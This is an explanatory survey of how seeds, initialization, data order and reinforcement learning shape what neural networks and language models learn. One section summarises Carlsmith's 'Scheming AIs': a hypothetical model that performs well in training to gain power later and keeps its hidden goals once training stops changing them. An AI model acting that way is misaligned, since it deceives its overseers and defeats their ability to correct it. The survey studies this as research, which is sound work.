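Different neural networks learn real images in a similar order, but this shared order disappeared on some artificial image sets that researchers built, even though the networks learned those sets successfully. It also disappeared when the researchers randomly shuffled the labels of real images, so that the networks could only memorise them. AdaBoost, a different kind of learning algorithm, learned real images in an order that bore little resemblance to the networks' order. The agreement therefore depends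 on both neural networks and natural data.

This fits Jordan's results, since networks that disagree on 5% of images agree on the other 95%. It is good evidence that training runs learn the images in a dataset in a similar order, but learning to classify one image isn't the same as learning a skill. A similar order also doesn't show that the early images were prerequisites for the later ones, because some images may be easier to learn.

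### How long the starting point matters

*Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (Sevetlidis and Pavlidis, 2026) surveys how history enters training and how long each effect lasts. Many algorithms add *momentum*, a running average of past adjustments that decays by a factor $\beta$ at each step. The influence of one adjustment halves after $\log 0.5/\log\beta$ steps, which is about 7 steps if $\beta$ is 0.9 and about 700 if it is 0.999. The order of the data has effects that last for an epoch or more, and the starting weights can influence an entire fine-tuning run.

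Sevetlidis and Pavlidis say training has memory if its history helps predict the next weight change even when we know the current weights and batch. As with Page's processes, this memory may vanish if the state includes everything else the program carries forward.

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, 2026) tested whether a trained network still reflects its initialization by varying the scale of the initial weights. They trained a nine-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 25 scales, the largest 25 times the smallest, with ten seeds for each. Under plain SGD with a low learning rate, the networks fitted over 99.5% of the training images at every scale, but average test accuracy ranged from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 hardly changed these accuracies.

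Other training methods removed most or all of the gap. It was 4.3 points with Adam, an algorithm that adapts how much it adjusts each weight. With a standard, well-tuned version of SGD, the gap was zero and accuracy was 94.2%.

Das and colleagues propose that under plain SGD, forgetting depends on the quantity

$$\frac{1}{b}\sum_{k}\eta_k^2,$$

where $b$ is the number of examples in a batch and $\eta_k$ is the learning rate at step $k$. A learning rate ten times as high therefore counts for as much as a hundred times as many steps. Larger batches slow forgetting twice over, because $b$ appears in the formula and because an epoch then has fewer steps.

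Two of their results are consistent with the formula. By the formula, a network trained with batches of 128 and a learning rate of 0.01 should have forgotten only slightly more than one trained with batches of 16 and a learning rate of 0.001. The gaps between scales were 23.8 and 22.8 points, so the two networks had forgotten about equally little. The number of epochs alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a run has had time to forget its start.

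These differences in ability are large, but they come from a deliberate and extreme change in the starting conditions. Das and colleagues averaged over random seeds at each scale, so the gaps they report don't measure how much ordinary runs differ by chance.

### Reversing the order of tasks

In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, September 2026), pairs of small networks with identical initial weights learned to recognise handwritten digits. One network in each pair learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned the two groups in the opposite order. Both then trained on all ten digits, with the same batches in the same order. Without this common phase, the networks would differ simply because each had forgotten some of the digits it learned first.

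In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks reached matching accuracy, which Mutlu defined in advance as both scoring at least 97% and differing by at most 0.2 points. They still disagreed on an average of 3.06% of test images. Their internal responses also differed, with an average score of 0.139 on a scale where 0 means perfect similarity. In a longer experiment with five pairs, the score was 0.190 after 50,000 steps of common training, so the difference showed no sign of fading.

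Task order may not have caused all of this divergence, since changing a single weight can also make networks diverge. Jordan notes that two ordinary runs of the same method tend to disagree about as often as each of them errs. After 10,000 steps of shared training, Mutlu's networks made errors on about 1.5% of images but disagreed on 2.74%. Task order therefore probably added to the disagreement, although a direct test would compare these pairs with pairs that had learned the tasks in the same order.

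Mutlu found lasting differences in internal responses and individual predictions, but almost none in ability. The experiment was a small study by one researcher and used only one easy dataset.

### Reversing the order of examples

Order can matter even within a single task, because adjustments made on two batches don't commute. Suppose SGD takes one step on batch A and then one on batch B. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients, which give the direction in which each batch's error rises fastest, and let $H_A$ and $H_B$ be the matrices that describe how these gradients change as the weights change. The step on A moves the weights by $-\eta g_A$, so the gradient on B becomes approximately $g_B-\eta H_B g_A$. If we do the same calculation with B first and subtract, the two orders leave the weights apart by about

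$$\eta^2\,(H_B\,g_A-H_A\,g_B).$$

LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, argues that these small differences mostly cancel when the order changes at random every epoch, but can add up when it stays the same. The test was addition modulo 9,973, which works like adding hours on a clock face with 9,973 hours. The network trained on 300,000 of the roughly 100 million possible sums, and LeDoux changed only the order of the examples:

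| Order of examples | Accuracy on unseen sums |
|---|---|
| Sorted by a repeating pattern in the first number, same order every epoch | 99.5% by epoch 487 |
| Shuffled once, same order every epoch | 99.5% by epoch 659 |
| Shuffled again every epoch (the usual method) | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs |
| Sorted by the answer | no better than chance |

Of all these experiments, this one shows the clearest effect of order on ability. The order also affected the network's internal representation of numbers. When LeDoux sorted the examples in a pattern that repeated every 99 numbers, the strongest frequency in that representation was 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded. The same frequency appeared with all six seeds, even though each seed selected different training examples. One of the six runs still failed to solve the task within 700 epochs and stalled at about 20 to 25% accuracy.

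But the result may not extend far. LeDoux tried the usual reshuffling with only one seed, and networks on such tasks sometimes generalise long after memorising the training examples, so 5,000 epochs may have been too few. LeDoux also deliberately chose a task with too little data for the usual method. In an easier version with 97 numbers and 26.5% of the possible sums, networks learned under every order except sorting by answer, and keeping the order fixed made training only about 20% faster. Order may therefore matter most when there is barely enough data to learn the task.

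### Abilities that appear in only some runs

Language models allow a more direct test because benchmarks measure many of their abilities separately. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports fifty complete training runs of small language models and finds that performance is largely stable across seeds. Larger models did better, and most of the improvement came after the first 1,000 steps. On some of the harder tests, all the models did no better than guessing, so their agreement there shows only that none had acquired the skill.

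Two other papers find that seeds can determine whether a model has an ability at all. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) examines emergent abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. Training a language model from scratch many times is expensive, so the researchers took two trained models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, and replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights. They then continued training on mixtures of web text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They did this 80 times for each mixture.

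Near the threshold where the ability emerges, the scores formed two peaks, with some runs doing well and others badly. The proposed explanation is that a small model has room for only some of the abilities its data could teach, and that the initialization and data order influence which ones it learns. However, the 80 runs shared most of their starting weights, so we can't tell from them how often models trained from scratch would differ.

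*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) follows models from the start of training, with ten initializations at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Some abilities appeared abruptly, when a model learned the attention patterns the task required. An attention pattern determines which earlier words a model draws on as it processes the current one. The overall error can therefore fall smoothly throughout training while a particular ability appears suddenly and partly by chance.

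Two peaks can look like a sudden jump when researchers train only one model of each size. Suppose that a run either learns a task and scores 60%, or fails to learn it and scores 25%. If a proportion $p$ of runs at a given size succeed, the average score is

$$25 + 35\,p.$$

Suppose $p$ rises steadily over five model sizes, from 10% to 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score also rises steadily, from 28.5% to 56.5%. But a researcher with one model of each size sees only scores of 25% and 60%. There is about a 57% chance that the scores are 25% up to some size and 60% at every larger size. In that case, the researcher would probably report that the ability emerges at a particular size, and another researcher with different seeds might report a different size.

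The same example shows how both sets of findings could be true. *PolyPythias* summarises each group of runs by its median and the range that contains the middle half. If two runs out of ten have learned a task, neither figure shows it, because they lie outside the middle half. As $p$ passes 50%, the median jumps from 25 to 60, even though $p$ itself changes gradually. The average moves smoothly but can take a value, such as 42.5, that no run scores.

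*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* reports that the chance of a model learning a skill rises with its size. A larger model may therefore learn reliably what a smaller one learns by luck, though it may still need luck for harder skills. So the random seed may matter a great deal for a skill that models of a given size can barely learn, and very little for one well within their reach.

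### When earlier training hinders later learning

A network's training history can also affect how well it learns something new. *Loss of plasticity* is a decline in a network's ability to learn from new data after long training. *Primacy bias* is a related problem in reinforcement learning, in which an agent fits its earliest experience so closely that it learns too little from later experience. Unlike the agents that stopped exploring in Pitfall, a network that has lost plasticity may receive useful data and still fail to learn from it.

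Units that stop learning may be one reason the effects of task order persist. Many networks use ReLU, which outputs zero whenever a unit's input is negative. If the input is negative for every example, the gradient through that unit is also zero, and training can no longer change it. Mutlu tested this explanation by replacing ReLU with LeakyReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs.

After 50,000 steps of common training, the internal difference between paired networks was 0.115 with LeakyReLU and 0.155 with ReLU. Disagreement on test images fell from 2.56% to 1.44%. The internal difference was smaller with LeakyReLU in all five pairs, but five pairs were too few for the result to be statistically significant.

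To measure how useful each network's internal responses were for further learning, Mutlu also froze the networks and trained a new, simple classifier on top of each. With 50 examples per digit, classifiers did 0.58 points better on the networks that had learned the low digits first, but with 500 they did only 0.09 points better. Task order had thus made new learning slightly harder for one group, though more data almost removed the difference.

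Longer training can also make a model less predictable when it is fine-tuned on a new task. Kwok and colleagues took versions of BERT saved after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of its original training and fine-tuned them on several language tasks. On two of the tasks, small changes at the start of fine-tuning separated the runs most in the version that had trained longest. They saw a similar effect with OLMo, a more recent language model, fine-tuned on mathematics problems. In image classifiers, however, longer initial training made fine-tuning more stable, so there is no general rule. These experiments measured whether runs ended up in the same region of weight space, and an unstable run may still learn its new task well.

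### High and low path dependence

Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses path dependence because of a worry that a model might perform well in training to gain power later. Carlsmith calls such a model a schemer. It would have to understand that it is in training and have goals that extend beyond the period over which training rewards it.

Carlsmith discusses AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger's distinction between high and low path dependence in training. If path dependence is high, separate runs can produce very different models, and it matters which properties a model acquires first. If it is low, separate runs produce similar models. A forecaster could then ignore how training unfolds and ask what kind of model it favours overall, such as the simplest one that scores well.

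People who expect low path dependence cite work by Mingard and colleagues, who compared how often SGD arrives at a given function with how often random weights that fit the training data produce it. The two frequencies were similar, which suggests that SGD mostly finds the functions that are common among all possible solutions. Carlsmith presents this evidence but is reluctant to rely much on the idea of path dependence.

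*Scheming AIs* discusses the *crystallization hypothesis*, which holds that a model that begins to perform well in order to protect its goals will keep those goals from then on. Because the model already does what training rewards, training creates no pressure to change them. In exploration terms, scheming would be a trap. It would then matter a great deal whether a model acquired acceptable goals before or after it understood its situation. Carlsmith suggests that developers train against schemer-like goals before the model gains that understanding.

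Carlsmith doubts that goals would stop changing. Suppose an altruist agrees to stack bricks for a million years, in return for a fortune to give away, while a machine adjusts his brain to make him better at it. He might come to love well-stacked bricks for their own sake. Carlsmith also credits Katja Grace with the point that many different goals would motivate the same good behaviour, so training could turn one into another without reducing reward.

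The experiments on seeds rule out the most literal form of low path dependence, since changing one weight leads to a network with different weights and different individual predictions. They support a weaker form, since fully trained image classifiers have nearly the same average accuracy on familiar data. Neither side can generalise from this to all abilities, because language models near a threshold, and networks trained on modular addition with very little data, can succeed or fail depending on the seed or the order of examples.

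Mingard's result also leaves room for differences between runs, because it compares frequencies over many runs. If half of all suitable random weights gave one function and half gave another, and SGD also arrived at each function half the time, the match would be perfect, but two runs would still have an even chance of ending up with different functions. Conversely, the order in which a model acquires two properties could determine the outcome, and every run could still reach the same outcome because they all acquire the properties in the same order, much as the networks of Hacohen and colleagues learned their images in a similar order.

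None of these experiments measured a model's goals. Two models with different goals might behave identically in training and differ only in unfamiliar circumstances. Jordan's finding that runs vary more on unfamiliar images is therefore probably the most relevant, though the differences were small. A direct test would be to train the same model many times, vary when it came to understand its own situation, and compare how the resulting models behave outside training. This would be very expensive with a model capable of such understanding. The language models in *PolyPythias* were small enough to train fifty times, but they did no better than guessing on several multiple-choice tests.

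## Can reinforcement learning take a language model beyond what it could already do?

A language model can already do many things before reinforcement learning begins. Its developers have trained it to predict enormous amounts of text, which produces a *base model*, and have often then trained it on examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning greatly improves its results in mathematics and programming. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives the model new abilities or only makes it more consistent at things it could already do occasionally. If it only adds consistency, the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, and a forecaster could estimate that limit by sampling many answers from the base model.

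### Rewarding correct answers

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model writes several answers to a problem and a program checks each one, for instance by comparing it with the known solution or by running tests on code. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the correct answers more likely.

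GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm, compares each answer with the others in its group. If the rewards are $r_1,\dots,r_G$, answer $i$ influences the update in proportion to

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

If only one answer in a group of 16 is correct, it scores 3.87 and the others score −0.26 each. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the scores are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

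Suppose the model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. A group of 16 answers then contains a success with probability $1-0.9999^{16}$, or about 0.16%, so the first success takes about 625 groups on average. Training rarely returns to a problem that often. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model for up to 450 steps, using 128 problems per step from a set of 2,000 and eight answers per problem. Each problem therefore came up about 29 times, and a problem with a one-in-10,000 success rate would have had only about a 2% chance of being solved even once.

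The robot arm that earned no reward in a billion frames faced the same difficulty. A language model usually avoids it because pretraining makes sensible answers likely from the start. But Yue and colleagues suggest that pretraining also confines the model. Answers very different from what it learned in pretraining are mostly nonsense and earn no reward, so reinforcement learning keeps reinforcing familiar kinds of answer.

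### Measuring what a model can reach

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

Researchers usually report the average over a set of problems. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems, A and B, with probability 0.1. After training, it solves A with probability 0.9 and never solves B:

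| | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass@1 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Average pass@64 | 0.999 | 0.50 |

The trained model does better with up to six attempts, but the base model does better with seven or more, so which one is "more able" depends on how many attempts we allow.

Training has added a skill, A, and removed the possibility of solving B. The base model hardly had B as a skill, since it succeeded at a rate of only 0.1, but even occasional success matters for later learning. In a further round of training, the base model would produce at least one correct answer to B in 81% of groups of 16 attempts, while the trained model would produce none and could learn nothing from B.

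Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a language model normally gives every possible answer some probability, however tiny. So a lost solution is normally still possible, but too rare to observe in practice. If 8,192 attempts all fail, we can be 95% confident only that the success rate is below about 1 in 2,700.

### The case for narrowing

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. For mathematics they used models with 7 to 32 billion weights. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them when each was allowed tens or hundreds of attempts per problem. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about nine points at 128 attempts.

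They also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through GRPO training and tested it on new problems from the competition mathematics collection Omni-MATH:

| Training steps | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the gain came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss came later. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only three on new ones, so overfitting may explain part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, pass@256 on the new problems ranged from 67.0% to 69.7%, and three algorithms slightly exceeded the base model. The evidence is stronger for narrowing under long training than for narrowing under RLVR in general.

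With so many attempts, a model could also reach the right number through faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked for this by reading the base model's answers to 25 school-level problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one answer contained sound reasoning.

Wu and colleagues counted the individual problems each model solved, because gains and losses can cancel out in an average. They studied several trained models, including two versions of ProRL, a 1.5-billion-weight model. Liu, Diao and colleagues had introduced ProRL in 2025 as evidence that prolonged training expands reasoning, and four researchers worked on both papers. The newer version of ProRL solved 48 problems that its starting model did not, but failed on 175 that its starting model solved. Both models solved another 2,388.

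Chance alone does not explain a ratio of nearly four to one. Two sets of attempts by the same model would succeed on slightly different problems, but there would be about as many gains as losses.

ProRL lost about 7% of the problems its starting model could solve, whereas two larger models, with 14 billion weights, each lost about 1%. The larger models were also trained differently, so size may not be the reason.

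### How training loses a rare solution

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) attributes narrowing to sampling only a small group of answers per problem. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight answers in a group of eight will be wrong 92% of the time. The problem then provides no training signal, but updates from other problems still change the model and can make the rare solution even rarer before training reinforces it.

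Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, prove that narrowing can happen without this kind of bad luck. They model reasoning as a Markov chain, a process that moves from one reasoning step to the next with fixed probabilities, where some steps are common and others are rare. Their proof uses exact average updates, as if every group contained infinitely many answers. Under several standard training algorithms with no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the probability of any correct path that contains a rare step eventually falls arbitrarily close to zero.

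A simplified example shows why. Suppose a model uses a common method 60% of the time and a rare method 10% of the time, and the rest of its answers always fail. The common method solves 90% of problems of a certain type, and only the rare method solves the other 10%. The average reward is

$$0.6\times0.9+0.1\times0.1=0.55.$$

The rare method gets an average reward of just 0.1, so training makes it less likely, even though only it solves the last tenth of the problems. This happens because the model cannot distinguish which problems need which method. If it could, it would learn to use both.

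Larger groups should help if the problem is missed successes, but not if a common method is crowding out a rare one. When Yue and colleagues increased the group size from eight to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook the trained one. This suggests that small groups are only part of the cause, although the larger-group run stopped after 220 steps.

Both explanations resemble an urn with strong reinforcement, because answers that are already common get more chances to become even more common. *Entropy*, a measure of how spread out a model's choices are, usually falls during this process. Researchers call a sharp fall *entropy collapse*. When it happens, the model stops trying alternatives it would need to explore.

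Falling entropy does not fully explain why a trained model solves fewer problems than its base model at large $k$. Yue and colleagues made a trained model's output more random until its entropy matched the base model's, and it still solved fewer. In ProRL, Wu and colleagues found that the model's wording became more varied while its final answers became less varied. The average entropy of individual word choices rose from 0.44 to 0.52, and the entropy of final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66.

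### Lost at the first step

In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) investigated where in an answer the alternatives disappear. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 9 − 5 − 7 or 4 × 7 − (9 − 5). A program can list every solution, so the researchers could measure what share of them a model found in 320 attempts per puzzle.

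A model with 3 billion weights, trained using PPO, found 33.7% of the solutions at step 50 but only 11.1% at step 275. Meanwhile, its pass@1 rose from 5.1% to 28.5%. Even on puzzles it solved at both steps, the share of solutions it found fell by half.

The model could often still complete solutions it had stopped finding. When Zhou and Li gave the later model only the first number and operation of a chosen solution type, such as "4 ×", it completed a solution of that type 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% without the hint. They identified 28 types of opening that the model had used at step 50 but never in 320 attempts at step 275. Given one of these openings, the later model completed a matching solution 53% of the time.

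The model had therefore become less likely to start these solutions, but no less able to carry them out. This resembles detachment in exploration, where an agent stops returning to a promising place. As a result, testing a model without hints can miss abilities that a short hint would reveal.

The first step is unusually important in Countdown because only a few calculations follow it. On mathematics problems that required longer reasoning, Zhou and Li also found that models' opening calculations became less varied, but later steps also caused failures. Less variety didn't always mean fewer solved problems. In models with 7 and 14 billion weights, the entropy of the first calculation fell by 30% and 41%, while average pass@64 over six tests hardly changed.

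### The case for expansion

The same Countdown experiment looks like expansion if we compare the trained model with its base model instead of with step 50. Pass@256 rose from 22.8% before training to 59.6% at step 50, then fell to 38.5% at step 275. But fewer than 3% of the base model's answers had a valid format, so some of the early gain may have come from learning to format answers.

Supporters of expansion argue that researchers find narrowing in subjects that pretraining has already covered well, such as mathematics. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) summarises ProRL's claim that prolonged training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. The count by Wu and colleagues gives limited support for this, since 39 of the 48 problems that the newer version of ProRL gained were outside mathematics.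 The older version also kept an advantage on three kinds of puzzle, including one type of graph colouring, up to the largest number of attempts tested.

On another graph-colouring task, the older version succeeded 96% of the time on one attempt, and its starting model 12%. With 2,048 attempts, both solved every problem. If the researchers had stopped at a few attempts, the older version would have seemed to have a new ability. The starting model tested on the first type of graph colouring might also solve those puzzles if given more attempts.

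*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) avoids part of this difficulty by using synthetic puzzles designed to require unfamiliar strategies. Staged reinforcement learning brought the model to a 100% pass rate on one family of puzzles. This is strong evidence that such training can produce a reliable skill on tasks unlike those the model has seen. However, the researchers designed the puzzles and the stages to make learning possible, so the result does not show how often ordinary training would do as well.

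The training that precedes reinforcement learning may also affect the result. Zhou and Li tested the publicly released 7-billion-weight OLMo-3 model after each of three stages: learning from example answers, learning from preferences between answers, and RLVR. Pass@64 was 78.1%, 78.4% and 82.8%, respectively, and the variety of first calculations changed little. In this case, single answers improved without a loss of breadth, though expansion at $k=64$ doesn't guarantee expansion at $k=8{,}192$.

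### New skills from old ones

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2026), Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue that language models learn new skills in reinforcement learning by combining old ones. In their controlled synthetic task, training on combinations produced new reasoning skills, according to *Composition-RL* (2026).

*Composition-RL* applies the idea by joining problems so that the answer to one becomes part of the next. Models trained on pairs then attempted chains of three, which they had not seen in training. Their average accuracy was much higher than that of models trained on ordinary single problems:

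| Model size (billions of weights) | Trained on single problems | Trained on pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 | 58.5% | 78.4% |

The models may have learned something general about combining answers, but they could also have reached the same scores by becoming more reliable on each part. If the three parts are independent and equally difficult, raising success on each from about 74% to 89% is enough to raise the overall score from 40.3% to 69.4%. These scores are averages rather than pass@k at large $k$, so we also can't determine from them whether the base model could already solve the chains occasionally.

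Improving reliability can nevertheless change what is possible in practice. Suppose a task has 30 independent steps and a model gets each step right half the time. It completes the task about once in a billion attempts, so no realistic amount of sampling would find a success. If training on shorter tasks raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model completes the long task 21% of the time. The same change can therefore be called "sharpening", because the model could already do each step, or "expansion", because it could not in practice complete the whole task.

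Training a model on separate skills often isn't enough to teach it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised accuracy on individual mathematical skills, often to above 69%, but in almost all cases the models failed when a problem required two of them together. Accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed close to zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) finds that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, but training on individual skills might not prepare a model to combine them.

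Skills that combine the same number of operations can become learnable at different times, depending on how the operations are arranged. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, also studied Countdown, treating each part of a calculation as a reusable skill. Their models learned to solve puzzles with more numbers than those in training, and to use arrangements of operations they had not practised. They mastered calculations that divide evenly into two parts before those that form a long chain, and continued to struggle when most of the work fell in the second part.

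### Equal scores, different prospects

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested how a model's existing strategies affect what it gains from reinforcement learning. They used arithmetic with unfamiliar symbols in place of numbers, so that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could not rely on what it had already learned. Some problems gave a starting number and a series of operations, and others gave the result and asked for the starting number.

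The researchers first taught separate copies of the model to solve problems of two to five steps. One group of copies learned to work forward through the operations, another learned to work backward from the result, and a third saw examples of both. All three groups reached about 80% accuracy. The researchers then used reinforcement learning on problems of six to nine steps, with three runs per group:

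| Strategies learned beforehand | Accuracy before, on short problems | Accuracy after, on longer problems |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | about 80% | about 50% |
| Forward only | about 80% | about 60% |
| Both | about 80% | at least 95% |

The models that knew both strategies learned which one suited each type of problem. The others got better at the one they already used but never discovered the alternative. Knowing a model's strategies would therefore have helped a great deal in predicting how much it could gain, whereas its current accuracy would have been a poor guide.

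This also helps explain why common methods don't always crowd out rare ones. Here, the model can keep both strategies because the wording of a problem shows which one is needed. Bu and colleagues' model has no such cue for when the rare path is necessary.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly refines existing strategies. It improved a strategy only when the training problems were harder than the earlier examples. Their experiments used one small model and lasted at most 1,000 steps, so longer training or a larger model might still lead to new strategies.

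### Longer training can go either way

Longer training gives a model more chances to find a rare success, but it also gives common solutions more time to crowd out others. Wu and colleagues followed a 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of RLVR. On the 30 problems of a 2025 mathematics competition, pass@256 rose from 70.0% to 73.3% partway through, then fell to 66.7%. On a larger set of olympiad problems, it fell from 88.0% to 79.7%.

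The number of training steps alone therefore doesn't predict the result. Training is more likely to expand a model's abilities when the model starts out knowing the component skills but rarely combines them, and when the training problems include some that it solves only occasionally. If the model can already solve most of the problems with repeated attempts, and training keeps rewarding its most common solutions, its abilities are more likely to narrow. These conditions fit the experiments, but no study has varied all of them together.

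### Keeping or adding solutions

Some remedies try to preserve rare solutions. Zhou's method samples eight answers for each problem from the untouched base model. If any is correct, the model trains on that problem with ordinary GRPO. Otherwise, a penalty keeps the model close to the base model on that problem. On Omni-MATH, this raised pass@1 from 25.1% to 29.0% and pass@256 from 68.3% to 73.0%, averaged over three runs.

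These figures need independent confirmation. The results for the base model and first GRPO run exactly match those in Yue and colleagues' tables, even though Zhou describes a different training set-up. Zhou also reports an average of 654 lost problems in one difficult subset but 201 among all problems. These numbers cannot both be right if they count the same thing.

Bu and colleagues prove that, in their theoretical setting, two simpler measures help preserve rare solutions: skipping easy problems and penalising the model everywhere for moving away from its starting point. Experiments with such penalties have given mixed results. Yue and colleagues found that a weak penalty left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 a lot. In a single run by Zhou, a stronger penalty raised pass@256 by about two points and lowered pass@1 by about one.

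Researchers can sometimes recover alternatives after training. Zhou and Li blended some of the later Countdown model's layers with the same layers from step 50. This raised the share of solutions found from 11.1% to 15.2% without reducing accuracy on single attempts (pass@1). Dividing the attempts equally between the two versions of the model raised the share to 21.1% but lowered pass@1 from 27.8% to 16.1%.

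Another approach guides exploration by choosing a strategy before the model starts reasoning. Zhou and Li spread attempts evenly over the possible openings of each puzzle, which raised the share of solutions found by 7.7 percentage points over ordinary sampling. This required a program that could already identify workable openings. Asking the model to use a different method had little effect, so outside knowledge of the options was probably important.

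A third approach trains the model on solutions from elsewhere. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-weight model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model. Its pass@k was well above the base model's at every $k$ they tried. Learning from a teacher, known as *distillation*, can add abilities, but only ones the teacher already has.

Wu and colleagues compared learning from example solutions with RLVR, using the same starting model and problems. On Minerva, pass@1 was higher after RLVR (40.8%) than after learning from examples (36.0%). But pass@256 rose from 63.2% for the starting model to 66.9% after learning from examples, and fell to 55.2% after RLVR. Examples widened the range of problems the model could solve and RLVR made it more reliable, which is a good reason to use them together.

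### Do these results apply to frontier systems?

The largest model in these comparisons had 32 billion weights, and most had 14 billion or fewer. Companies' most advanced systems are probably much larger, and their developers use far more computing power and a wider range of tasks. The smaller losses in Wu and colleagues' 14-billion-weight models are weak evidence that narrowing may become less serious with size, though those models already solved most of the test problems. Yue and colleagues' mathematics tests included models with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights that had the same kind of training, and the base model overtook the trained one at every size.

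Most of these experiments also gave the model only one chance to answer before the program checked it. A system that can run code, read the error and try again receives information that was not in its original weights. Yue and colleagues suggest that such repeated interaction, along with further scaling, might produce the new abilities they did not observe.

Outside researchers often cannot test this directly because they don't have the version of a frontier model from just before reinforcement learning. A high score for the finished model doesn't show what the earlier version could have done with thousands of attempts. Even a developer with both versions might find thousands of attempts too expensive for tasks that take many hours. The developer could instead train copies of the earlier version on different mixtures of tasks and see which abilities each copy reliably gains or loses.

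## When does an average over many runs mispredict a single learner?

A developer who trains several copies of a model will usually average their results. That average is a good forecast for the next copy if the runs end up close together, but a bad one if they scatter, as in the two sealed rooms, where half the runs earn 1 and half earn 0. It can also fail, less obviously, when a few exceptional runs account for most of the average.

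### A gamble that grows on average and shrinks in most runs

Baumann and colleagues take their main example from economics. An agent starts with a wealth of 100 and bets a fraction $\alpha$ of it on a fair coin flip. Heads wins 50% of the stake and tails loses 40%. The agent then plays again with its new wealth.

The agent gains an average of 5% of its stake each round, so its expected wealth after $T$ rounds is $100(1+0.05\alpha)^T$. This is highest if the agent stakes everything every time. But if it does, one head and one tail together multiply its wealth by $1.5\times0.6=0.9$, so in a run with equal numbers of heads and tails, its wealth shrinks by about 5% a round.

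To find the best stake for a single long run, suppose it contains $H$ heads in $T$ rounds. Its final wealth is $100(1+0.5\alpha)^H(1-0.4\alpha)^{T-H}$. In a long run, $H/T$ approaches one half, so the logarithm of wealth grows per round by

$$g(\alpha)=\tfrac12\ln(1+0.5\alpha)+\tfrac12\ln(1-0.4\alpha).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{0.5}{1+0.5\alpha}=\frac{0.4}{1-0.4\alpha},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \alpha=\tfrac14.$$

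With a quarter staked, one head and one tail multiply wealth by $1.125\times0.9=1.0125$, which is growth of about 0.6% a round. With half staked, they multiply it by exactly 1. Any larger constant stake loses money in the long run. After 100 rounds, the results are:

| Stake each round | Expected wealth | Median wealth | Runs that end above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 13,150 | 0.52 | 14% |
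| Half | 1,181 | 100 | 46% |
| A quarter | 346 | 186 | 69% |

When the agent stakes everything, more than half of the expected wealth comes from runs with at least 71 heads, which occur only about once in 62,000 runs. A simulation of 1,000 runs will almost certainly include none of these, so even its average will usually be far below 13,150.

Baumann and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers trained PPO, the widely used algorithm that failed on the robot-arm task, to play this gamble. Its policies were less ruinous than staking everything, but the agents still ended up with less than they started with. PPO is designed to increase the expected total reward, a goal that conflicts with growth in a typical run.

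### The delivery robot

The delivery robot's direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average, with a 1% risk of destruction each time, while the safe route earns 80. The expected value is a sensible guide here if we calculate it over enough trips, although Baumann and colleagues use this example, too, as a warning about expected values.

A robot earns 90 points for each direct trip it survives, so its expected total after $n$ trips is

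$$90\,(0.99+0.99^2+\dots+0.99^n)=8{,}910\,(1-0.99^n).$$

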